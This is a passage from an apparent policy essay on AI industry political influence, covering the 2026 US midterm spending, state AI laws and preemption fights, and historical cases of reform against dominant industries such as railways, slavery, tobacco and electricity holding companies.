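Supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. In December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the states could keep enforcing their laws unless a court or Congress stopped them. The White House asked Congress for a preemption law in March 2026, but Congress hadn't passed one by the midterms. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would also have overridden some state laws.

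These failures are some of the best evidence for the premise that keeping a law takes less leverage than passing it. Once California and New York had laws, the industry needed a majority in Congress to get rid of them, and it couldn't build one even with a friendly president and Republican control of both houses. However, the laws are only a year or so old and cost companies little, and the industry might try harder to remove an expensive one.

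The industry did better with the White House than with Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI companies and their leaders joined other businesses in giving millions to Trump's inauguration and got policy influence in return. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen received seats on a White House AI council. It also reports that the White House helped Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai avoid testifying to the Senate about child safety.

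Neither group can prove that the money caused these decisions, since Trump may have favoured the industry anyway. But an administration can help a company without a public vote, which makes this kind of influence harder for opponents to stop than preemption was. Such influence is also unreliable, because the same administration cut off Anthropic's models.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

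Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Moore reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025) that the network had $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter regulation. It favours light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

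Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, Fairshake and its allies spent tens of millions of dollars against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. They meant his defeat as a warning to other politicians. Fairshake also gave smaller sums to many candidates who were bound to win and would remember the favour.

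Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on the states. The American Technology Excellence Project could work anywhere in the country, and another committee covered California. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a New York Times report that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI. Focusing on the states was sensible because only they had passed the kind of laws that worried the industry, and state campaigns are usually cheap.

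Two former members of Congress founded Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million in two instalments to a nonprofit in the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money couldn't be used on elections. That condition may not have made much difference, because a gift that pays for a group's other work leaves it more money for campaigns.

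Several smaller groups made a more populist appeal. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, wants stronger regulation. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI while warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. You Can Push Back supports AI regulation with money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

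Voters often couldn't have known that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) looked at more than 300 online campaigns. An advertisement for a Democrat in Utah praised him for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while one for a Republican in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior". Avoiding the subject of AI makes sense if AI is unpopular, because a company can help an ally win without defending AI to voters. But a candidate who wins this way has no public mandate for the industry's policies.

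### The New York primary

The most expensive AI contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which Bores ran in. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, or 42% of their primary spending. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports spending of more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. That total of about $23 million is higher than Sledge's, perhaps because it includes later reports or allied groups.

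Bores, who had co-authored a state AI law, lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. His defeat was the sort of warning Leading the Future wanted to send, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't elect an opponent of regulation. It is also unclear whether the advertisements decided the race. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and Lasher had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after representing the area for decades.

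Other politicians could have concluded from the result that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of attack advertising, or that the law can attract even more money in support while the attacks make its author famous. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future hasn't run another attack campaign on anything like that scale.

### The November results

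By the autumn, Leading the Future had become much more cautious. Sledge reported that the group had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million. AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Several campaign finance experts thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, tracked twelve competitive races that had drawn crypto or AI money and had results by the morning after the election. Leading the Future had spent money on two of them, and its candidates lost both. Stan reports that it spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, it had spent $509,000 to help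 Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost to the sitting Democrat.

Alliance for a Better Future backed losing Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races. The groups that wanted more regulation had mixed results. Public First and You Can Push Back were on the winning side in Colorado's 8th district, but Public First also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who went on to lose.

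Local votes on data centres gave a clearer result. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 places with ballot measures voted against unchecked data centre development. Voters were deciding the question itself, so they didn't have to rely on an AI company's view of their interests, and a swing towards either party can't easily explain such a lopsided result. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their own area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life.

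The results reveal a form of local leverage that the closing-window argument tends to omit. AI companies may need fewer workers each year, but for now they need more land, power and water, and local voters can often refuse to supply them. A company can build elsewhere if one town refuses, but that becomes much harder if almost every town does. The results don't show that 40 communities want limits on the political power of AI companies, because people voting against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills, noise or water.

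### Adding up the money

Published totals for the campaign range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending on primaries by Leading the Future and Public First |
| $72.3 million | A count of AI super PAC spending up to 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats, in White's count |
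| Over $180 million | Gifts to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors by September |
| $250 million | Spending by the crypto and AI industries combined |

The two November counts probably differ in which groups and late payments they include. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), gives $170 million for crypto alone. Subtracting that from the combined $250 million leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with the $79 million figure. The $180 million figure is much higher because it is the amount donors gave, not the amount groups had spent on federal candidates. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding contributions, money in hand and spending together, because they are the same money at different stages.

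Even the $180 million may leave out some AI money. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, which isn't an AI group. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on 3 December, shows that it spent $471 million in 2026 and had $3.5 million left in late November, while Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. MAGA Inc. spent about six times as much as all the AI super PACs together spent on federal races, so AI money was a small part of the election's total spending.

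### How much the election results prove

Any group that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly in 2026. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026) cites an NBC projection of at least 258 House seats for Democrats, which would be their most since 1993. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* reports that 3% of the main Republican Senate super PAC's general election spending went to the winning side, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart. Leading the Future's losses in the Carolinas are therefore little evidence of a backlash against AI. A better test would be whether Republicans with AI money did worse than similar Republicans without it.

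Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. Fairshake's spokesman boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so it could claim a long list of winners.

Those payments shouldn't be dismissed as padding, because a company that wants to influence a committee vote in 2027 needs members of Congress to take its calls, even if they would have won without its money. Ansolabehere and colleagues found little evidence that contributions change votes, but the studies they reviewed would rarely detect influence over the wording of an amendment.

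Unspent money can also deter legislators. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million is twice what it spent on the whole general election, and the group could spend it all on a few primaries in 2028. A legislator who expects such an attack might never introduce a bill, and no study of votes or election results would include that decision. This deterrence had limits. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. But introducing a bill is easy, so fear of the industry would more likely show up in bills that never got a hearing.

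The threat of campaign spending also becomes less frightening when the spending fails. Brown won back a Senate seat in 2026 despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him. Some of Leading the Future's donors seemed to lose confidence too. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give the network another $25 million and called the matter a distraction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Donors could still change their minds before 2028.

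A lot of the AI money supported regulation. In the spring, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counted $8.15 million from "pro-innovation" groups and $3.56 million from "pro-safety" ones. By November the pro-safety groups had spent more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that all the money was against regulation, but that was no longer true of election spending.

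This split weakens the premise that AI-empowered actors will oppose safeguards, at least for product safety rules. It is weaker evidence about structural safeguards, because Anthropic supports testing and disclosure but might still oppose a law that gave half its shares to the public. Both sides of the campaign also depended heavily on money from people with a stake in AI companies. If those companies agreed to oppose a safeguard, its supporters would have to find most of their money elsewhere.

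### What the record means for the weak and strong versions

The industry increased its spending between 2023 and 2026, which by itself would have made laws harder to enact, as the weak version predicts. But citizens also gained leverage, because more of them cared about AI and were prepared to vote on it. Supporters of regulation lost to a veto in 2024, but they then defeated preemption by 99 votes to 1, passed two state laws, and saw voters side with them in almost every local data centre contest. For product safety rules, citizens probably gained more leverage than the industry did.

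The weak version still holds, though less neatly. AI companies got the toughest parts removed from both state laws, gained access to the White House, and spent very little compared with what they could afford. AI super PACs spent $79 million, less than 0.2% of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which Campaign Legal Center puts at $41 billion. If that market grows tenfold, the industry could spend ten times as much on politics without using a larger share of its revenue. As New York and South Carolina suggest, more money might not bring more success, but it would let the industry contest many more races and bills at once.

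Public anger could also be temporary. People noticed AI in 2026 partly because it affected their electricity bills and threatened their jobs, and a company can respond by paying for its own power plants or offering generous benefits to the communities where it builds. That would remove many people's reason to object without reducing the company's political influence. If people still objected after such concessions, that would be better evidence that the public wants control over AI and not only compensation.

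The four years are much weaker evidence about the strong version. They rule out the claim that the point of no return for product safety laws had passed by the end of 2025. They can't rule out a later point of no return, because AI hadn't yet taken away people's power to strike, refuse orders or run the government. The midterms are also no evidence that they were the last good opportunity to enact safeguards. That view isn't absurd for someone who believes the strong version, but it would fit an industry defeat and an industry victory equally well.

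### What the next Congress could settle

The Congress that sits from January 2027 will provide a better test, because voters have just given power to the Democrats, the party more willing to regulate AI. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over what to do. Some want to start with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Others want independent audits of the most advanced models, liability for harm that AI causes, or a halt to new data centres. One party insider told them that the party had competing factions and no plan.

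A federal disclosure law would be weak evidence that there is still time to enact safeguards, because the leading companies already have to comply with similar state laws. Bills that would cost the companies a lot would be more informative. Mandatory audits or liability would test whether Congress can restore what legislators took out of the state laws. Senator Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI companies and progressive Democrats' tax proposals to protect workers would test whether Congress can enact structural safeguards. If even one of these bills passed over the united opposition of the leading companies, it would be strong evidence that there was still time.

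A bill's failure would be harder to interpret. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. If Democrats have 258 House seats, they would need at least 32 Republican votes to override a veto there. If both houses passed a bill and Trump vetoed it, that would show that the industry couldn't control Congress, though it might have needed only the president's support. A bill that never reached a vote might have failed because of lobbying or because Democrats couldn't agree. Comparing each draft with the final text would help, particularly if reporters could find out who asked for the changes.

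The worst sign would be preemption, in which Congress passes a modest national standard and, in exchange, forbids the states from going further. The industry would then have won from a Democratic Congress what it couldn't get from a Republican one, despite hostile voters and a bad election. That would be stronger evidence for the weak version than any spending total. It would also prevent stronger laws in the states, the only places where supporters of AI safety laws have won so far.

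## Reforms won against industries that were already dominant

The 2026 elections tested an AI industry that was new to politics. Railways, slave-owners, landowners, electricity companies and cigarette makers were much more established when reformers beat them. If that happens regularly, the strong version of the closing-window argument is seriously weakened. But the well-known cases are a biased sample, because people remember reforms that passed better than ones that died in committee. Including two failures, the American climate bill of 2009 and the lawsuits against gun makers, partly corrects for this.

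### The railways

Railways made up 63% of the value of the American stock market in 1900, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. Many farmers lived near only one line and had to pay whatever it charged, while large shippers such as Standard Oil got secret discounts. In the 1870s, farmers in the Granger movement, a network of rural associations, persuaded several states to regulate rates. These state controls worked badly and were sometimes corrupt, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. In 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating journeys that crossed their borders.

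That left the job to Congress, which passed the Interstate Commerce Act within four months. It had considered more than 150 railway bills over nearly twenty years, as Gordon notes in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Farmers and merchants wanted the law, and so did some railway managers, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. Railways kept undercutting the prices they had agreed among themselves. Albert Fink, who organised some of these agreements, suggested in 1876 that the agreements might need government authority to hold. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* takes this as evidence that the railways wanted the state to run their cartel. If so, the act disappointed them at first, because it banned railways from pooling their traffic or earnings.

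The Interstate Commerce Act long disappointed the railways' customers. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first important federal regulator, but gave it few powers. *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, by Kearney, Speta and colleagues, includes an account by the legal historian James Ely of how little the commission could do. It needed a court to enforce its orders, and the courts reopened the facts each time. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission couldn't set rates, and in 1903 the commission wrote that its orders had "no binding effect". Ely thinks Congress may never have been serious about regulating the railways, since the law had already satisfied the public demand for action.

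Congress finally gave the commission real powers in the Hepburn Act of 1906, after rate increases had angered passengers and shippers. The House passed the bill in about two weeks. In the Senate, allies of the railways tried to weaken it with "amendment after amendment" (DocsTeach, *Hepburn Rate Bill*). Senator Nelson Aldrich arranged for a sworn enemy of President Theodore Roosevelt to sponsor the president's bill (James 1999, *Rail Regulations Caused Friction in Senate 1906*). The act let the commission set maximum rates, but only after it had condemned the existing ones at a hearing, and left the courts to decide what counted as reasonable.

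The commission later grew close to the industry. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that it had come to depend on the railways for political support. Congress put lorries under the commission's control in 1935, which helped shield the railways from competition, and later allowed railways to set rates jointly, much as Fink had wanted. Thomas Merrill, another contributor to Kearney and colleagues, describes the published price lists that railways had to file as an "illusion" of regulation, because almost nobody read them. Congress abolished the commission at the start of 1996, after 109 years, when most customers could send their goods by road or air instead. It had protected customers for a much shorter time.

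### Slavery and the Corn Laws

British slave-owners and the merchants who traded with them formed a lobby called the West India Interest. Its allies included the government's chief whip, William Holmes, who was also the agent for the colony of Demerara. *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor, 2020) describes how the lobby and its allies blocked reform without openly refusing it. When Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed gradual abolition in 1823, the government answered with resolutions that promised progress but required nothing. A year later it imposed rules on Trinidad that the planters had written.

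The proslavery lobby lost its protectors when the Tory party split over Catholic rights in 1829 and the Whigs took office the next year. At Christmas 1831, around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", seats with so few voters that planters could place allies in them. According to *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024), more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won seats at the next election.

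The revolts also changed the owners' financial interests. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where revolts had occurred. One would expect the reverse from a simple contest of interests. Leon-Ablan argues that revolts made slaves less valuable as property, so owners became more willing to give them up for money.

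Slave owners received £20 million, 40% of government spending that year. The people they had enslaved received no compensation, and adults had to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Abolition has never been reversed, though planters kept their land and replaced some of the lost labour with indentured workers from overseas.

Landowners were even more powerful than planters, because they dominated both houses of Parliament. From 1815, the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain, which raised the price of bread. Manufacturers funded the Anti-Corn Law League to campaign against the laws, and landowners and tenant farmers formed an Anti-League in response. In 1844, Conservative members voted 308–1 against even considering repeal. Two years later, in the same Parliament, 114 of them voted for repeal, as Irwin (2018) recounts in *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal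 of the Corn Laws*.

In between, potato blight had reached Ireland, and the Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, had changed his mind. Only a third of his party followed him, so he needed the votes of the opposition Whigs. His government fell on the night the Lords passed the bill. *Ideology, party and interests in the British Parliament of 1841–47* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 2003) finds that the Conservatives who followed him tended to represent places that leaned more towards free trade, so they may have been answering to their voters as much as to Peel.

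Peel cut the Corn Law duties over three years and offered landowners cheap loans to drain their fields. He also presented repeal as a way to preserve the landowners' hold on Parliament, by removing a grievance that might unite the middle and working classes behind more radical demands. Britain didn't return to general protection until the 1930s. But landowners gave up income and kept most of their political power, so repeal is a poor model for a safeguard meant to limit an industry's power.

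### Electricity and tobacco

By the 1920s, financiers controlled much of America's electricity through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. If half the shares are enough to control a company, a holding company can control a $100 million power company with $50 million. A second holding company can control the first with $25 million, and a third can control the second with $12.5 million. Someone who buys half of the third company controls the power company with $6.25 million. By 1932, three groups controlled nearly half of the country's electricity, according to the SEC Historical Society. After the stock market crash, 53 holding companies with $1.7 billion in securities failed.

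A federal inquiry filled 84 volumes with evidence about these companies, and in 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt backed a bill to abolish many of them. The companies called the bill a "death sentence" and fought it with the forged telegrams. A Senate committee under Hugo Black traced more than 14,000 telegrams to eleven places. In Warren, Pennsylvania, a company representative had signed 1,300 of them with names from the city directory, according to *Bogus Telegrams*, a July 1935 newspaper report on Papers Past. The scandal helped pass the bill before Black's own heavy-handed methods, including sweeping searches of private telegrams and tax returns, caused a backlash.

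The House had weakened the "death sentence" provision, and the final Public Utility Holding Company Act was a compromise that let a holding company keep one connected regional system, and sometimes more. Even so, regulators spent the next two decades breaking up most of the national groups. Congress loosened the act in 1992 and repealed it in 2005. It probably lasted 70 years partly because regulators had used it to break up the companies with the most reason to attack it.

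Cigarette makers held out much longer. In 1964, when the US surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer, about four in ten American adults smoked. Congress responded by putting a mild warning on packets and barring states from requiring a stronger one. For three decades, smokers who sued almost always lost, because juries thought they had chosen to smoke.

In 1994, leaked documents revealed that one company had privately considered nicotine addictive since the 1960s. Mississippi then sued the industry for the cost of treating smokers who relied on public health care. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, didn't work against a state, and other states followed. In 1998 the industry agreed to pay 46 states about $200 billion over 25 years. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* explains that an earlier deal would have cost the industry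 $368 billion and given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, but it needed approval from Congress. The companies raised prices to cover the payments, so smokers paid much of the cost.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA couldn't regulate tobacco without a new law. Philip Morris, the market leader, had fought the agency in that case, but in February 2000 it announced that it wanted FDA regulation. The bill that followed came out of long negotiations between health groups and Philip Morris, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. Rival companies complained that it would protect the leader's position. The bill became law in 2009, with a clause that forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine.

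### Two reforms that failed

The House passed a bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Its supporters had a popular new president and large majorities in both houses. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2007 that the government could regulate these gases under existing law, so industry faced regulation either way. Several large companies, including the power company Duke Energy, supported a cap. To win over other companies, the bill's sponsors planned to give away most emission permits in the early years.

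Senate leaders abandoned the Waxman-Markey climate bill in July 2010 without a vote because they couldn't find 60 senators to support it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode's *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019) estimates that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That is a modest effect for a large campaign, but it was valuable to the bill's opponents because the contest was close. The deep recession and the Democrats' loss of a Senate seat in January 2010 also hurt the bill.

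The lawsuits against gun makers were modeled on those against tobacco companies. From 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued to recover the costs of gun violence. In March 2000 one large maker, Smith & Wesson, agreed to change how it designed and sold its guns in return for relief from some of the suits. Gun owners boycotted it, its sales collapsed, and no other large maker followed. In 2005 Congress passed a law, still in force, that shields the whole industry from most such suits.

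Gun makers were a tiny industry compared with tobacco, but they won because millions of gun owners based their votes on the issue and punished anyone who compromised, including a gun company. Economic models that explain blocking mainly by money would have predicted a much easier fight for the cities.

### The cases compared

Each wait in the table begins when the industry was already powerful and faced an organised challenge. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement.

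| Case | Power at its height | From dominance to reform | What broke the resistance | What reformers conceded | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | 63% of US stock market value | 16 years to a weak law (1871–1887), 35 to a stronger one (1906) | Farmers and merchants, a court ruling, rate rises | Review by courts, no standard for fair rates | Until 1996, but increasingly to the railways' benefit |
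| British slavery | Allies among ministers and dozens of MPs | 44 years (1789–1833) | Revolt in Jamaica, a Tory split, electoral reform | £20 million and years of unpaid labour | To the present |
| Corn Laws | Control of both houses of Parliament | 31 years (1815–1846) | Manufacturers, famine, Peel's change of mind | Gradual cuts, drainage loans | About 85 years |
| US electricity holding companies | Three groups with nearly half the electricity | About 10 years (1925–1935) | The crash, a federal inquiry, forged telegrams | A weaker "death sentence" | 70 years |
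| US tobacco | About four in ten adults as customers | 34 years to the settlement (1964–1998), 45 to the act (2009) | Leaked documents, state lawsuits, Philip Morris's switch | Relief from state suits, no ban on cigarettes | Both still in force |
| US climate bill | Over 80% of US energy from fossil fuels | No cap after 22 years (1988–2010) | Nothing | Free permits | Never passed |
| Suits against US gun makers | Millions of committed voters | Congress barred most suits after 7 years (1998–2005) | Nothing | Nothing | The industry's shield is still in force |

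Five successes refute the claim that nobody can reform an industry once it dominates. They are weak evidence of how often reform succeeds, because nobody has a full list of the attempts.

Most of these industries had also started to weaken before they lost. Farming was shrinking as a share of the British economy. The economist George Stigler, quoted by the Mises Institute, thought this alone would have ended the Corn Laws, even if Richard Cobden, the League's leading speaker, had been ineffective. The crash had ruined dozens of holding companies by 1935. By 1998 only about a quarter of American adults smoked. Historians still dispute whether Caribbean sugar was in decline before abolition.

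The railways are the clearest example of an industry that lost to reformers near the height of its power. They are probably the best comparison for AI companies, which are still growing. The comparison is not encouraging, because reform took 35 years to gain real force and the regulator ended up close to the industry.

The reforms also took roughly 30 to 45 years, except in the case of the electricity companies, which a crash had exposed. Reform at that pace would come too late if AI changed the balance of power within ten years.

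### Whether the same conditions could arise for AI

A crisis or scandal preceded all five reforms, but such events helped only when they made the industry's position harder to defend. In April 2010 a rig drilling for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a huge oil spill, yet the climate bill failed three months later. The spill even somewhat hurt the bill's chances, because senators had hoped to win votes for it by allowing more offshore drilling.

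AI will probably cause accidents that help product safety rules pass, but structural safeguards may never have a crisis to help them pass, because the loss of influence they address is gradual. In the electricity case, investigators spent years gathering evidence about who owned what before Congress acted, and that evidence turned a dull subject into a scandal. Congress could partly solve the problem for AI by using its subpoena power in the same way, to examine who controls AI companies, what they spend on politics and how their chatbots answer questions about AI laws. A company caught secretly tilting those answers against a bill would be in much the same position as the men behind the telegrams in the electricity case.

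Rival businesses supplied money and organisation in the railway and Corn Law campaigns. Businesses that rent AI from a few suppliers could end up like the farmers served by only one railway, and they might support rules against high prices or favouritism, which would help to spread economic power. The same businesses would have little reason to support a law that reserved jobs for people, because they would be saving money by replacing workers. Publishers, insurers and other electricity users also have disputes with AI companies, but none is mainly about human influence.

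AI companies are already split, and have funded both sides of the election campaigns. Past splits suggest caution about how much this will help reform. Philip Morris changed sides when regulation suited it, and Smith & Wesson nearly went out of business after doing so. Peel's followers may be a more useful precedent, because many of them had voters who would gain from repeal of the Corn Laws. Politicians whose districts have few AI investors and many displaced workers would be in a similar position.

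States and courts acted before Congress on railways and tobacco, and California and New York have already done so on AI. Congress can block such action, as it did for cigarette warnings in 1965 and gun lawsuits in 2005, but blocking it doesn't always help the industry. When the Supreme Court ended state control of interstate railway rates, the public pressed Congress to act, and it passed a federal law within months. The gun law left a similar gap, which Congress has not filled in two decades because most of the majority that passed the law wanted the gap to stay. Preemption of state AI laws would therefore be more dangerous to reformers if it came from a Congress that opposed regulation than if it came from a court.

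Delay may affect compensation more than any other condition. Forty percent of current US federal spending would be about $2.8 trillion, almost enough to buy three companies worth a trillion dollars each. Revolts lowered the value of slaves, so owners accepted less compensation, but if AI companies keep growing, each year of delay will make a buyout more expensive. That growth would help a government pay only if it had managed to tax it, and the companies would have fought the tax.

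The climate bill failed despite a crisis, a divided industry, a helpful court and generous compensation. One likely reason is that it imposed immediate costs for benefits that were decades away and hard to see. Structural safeguards have the same weakness. A limit on what AI systems may own would cost investors money in its first year, and even if it worked perfectly, voters might never notice the harm it had prevented.

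### Reformers whom somebody still needed

The most serious objection to taking comfort from these cases is that earlier reformers had leverage from people's work, taxes and numbers. Advanced AI could remove the leverage that comes from work and taxes, and make numbers matter less. Abolition seems at first to answer this objection, because enslaved people had no vote and almost no legal rights but still helped to win their freedom.

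Revolts by enslaved people changed votes in London because slave owners depended on their labour. A revolt stopped work, destroyed crops and made the whole investment look unsafe. People whom AI had replaced couldn't impose that kind of loss. The enslaved also had allies in Britain, where more than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833. Many were women, who couldn't vote but lived in a country that needed them. If nearly everyone lost their leverage at once, there might be no such outsiders to help.

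The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 is a similar case. Most working men couldn't vote, but factories needed their labor, and a wave of strikes in 1842 had stopped much of industrial Britain. Fear of an alliance between these workers and the middle class led some Conservatives to support repeal, much as fear of revolution leads elites to extend the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. In both cases, people with little formal power had considerable actual power. AI could leave people in the opposite position, with their legal rights intact but little actual power.

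The electricity and tobacco cases are better evidence against the strong version, because strikes played hardly any part in them. Electricity customers could vote, and sick smokers had state governments that wanted to recover the cost of treating them. A determined legislature and a few state lawyers were enough to defeat very rich companies. Votes, legislation and lawsuits would still exist in an automated economy, at least formally.

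Both campaigns also depended on employees who revealed what their side had done. The manager of the telegraph office in Warren told the Senate about the city directory. Many of the leaked tobacco documents came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied thousands of pages while sorting them for a cigarette company's lawyers. Sorting documents is among the first jobs that AI can do. A company whose AI systems handled its lobbying and its legal files would have far fewer people who could expose it.

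The railway reforms fall in between. Farmers had votes, and the railways also needed their freight. AI companies will need customers too, and for some time many of them will be ordinary people. If businesses run largely by AI came to do most of the buying, a boycott by people would hurt AI companies much less.

### What the delays cost

In April 1792, William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the slave trade at once. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, had the word "gradually" added to the motion, as Mullen (2021) describes in *Henry Dundas*. The amended motion passed, but the trade continued until 1807, and in those fifteen years British ships carried off more than half a million Africans. Defenders of Dundas reply that the Commons had rejected immediate abolition a year earlier and would have done so again. The amendment may therefore have caused only part of the delay.

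Slavery continued in the colonies for another generation after the slave trade ended. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, according to Higman, a historian of the region. Deaths outnumbered births in most of the sugar colonies. Many abolitionists had expected that ending the trade would force owners to treat enslaved people better and that slavery would then fade away, so they barely campaigned for more than a decade. A partial reform can delay further reform if its supporters think the work is done, as Congress seems to have thought about the railways after 1887.

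Tobacco killed more people, though it is harder to say how many of them died because of the delay. The surgeon general's 2014 report estimated that smoking had caused more than 20 million early deaths in the United States over the previous fifty years. Many of those people would have smoked under any realistic law, and taxes and advertising bans reduced smoking long before 2009. But if stronger laws in the 1960s would have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, the delay caused two million deaths.

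Delay in regulating the railways did much less harm. Average freight rates fell for most of the late nineteenth century, even without an effective regulator, so the harm was mainly to farmers and small shippers who paid more than their larger rivals. Waiting also has some benefits. By 1906 Congress knew from experience that a commission without the power to set rates didn't work.

Carbon emissions may be the closest match for the harm that gradual disempowerment would cause, because they accumulate. Much of the carbon dioxide released since 2010 will remain in the atmosphere for centuries, and a cap passed today would limit only future emissions. Ownership also accumulates, so a tax on AI profits enacted in 2040 would not touch any fortunes and influence that owners had already built up. A government can reverse this accumulation, as American regulators did when they broke up the electricity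 groups, but it took them about twenty years and the backing of the Supreme Court.

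## How safeguards can be made hard to repeal

The law that broke up America's electricity holding companies lasted 70 years, but throughout that time citizens had leverage because the government needed their work and taxes. Enacting a structural safeguard early helps only if it lasts after people have lost much of that leverage.

Entrenchment means making a law or institution harder to repeal than an ordinary statute. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal from functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment means changing the legal rules for elections, repeal or constitutional amendment. Functional entrenchment means adopting policies that strengthen allies or weaken opponents, without changing those rules. For example, Sachs explains on the blog OnLabor that white conservatives in the American South used restrictive labour law in the 1940s to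 help themselves stay in office.

In *Entrenchment* (2019), the sociologist Paul Starr uses the word more broadly, for social arrangements such as inherited wealth that become hard to undo, whether or not anyone planned it. In this sense, an AI company becomes more entrenched every time a ministry moves its records onto the company's servers.

### Constitutional amendments and unamendable clauses

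An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and then from 38 of the 50 states. Repealing an amendment takes the same majorities, so 13 states can protect one that most of the country has come to dislike. Thirteen states can also block a new amendment, and the states haven't ratified a newly proposed one since 1971.

The two-term limit on presidents has held since 1951, though several presidents since then were popular enough to seek a third term. Prohibition lasted less than 14 years. Millions of people ignored it, enforcement collapsed, and the states ratified its repeal in 1933.

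Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. Germany's 1949 constitution doesn't allow amendments that would abolish democracy or human dignity, and nobody has circumvented that rule. Honduras had a similar clause protecting its ban on re-electing presidents. In 2012 its congress dismissed four of the five judges who decided constitutional cases. The new court set the ban aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led the congress in 2012, won a second term. Even if the text of an unamendable clause stays the same, its meaning depends on who appoints the judges.

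### Supermajority rules

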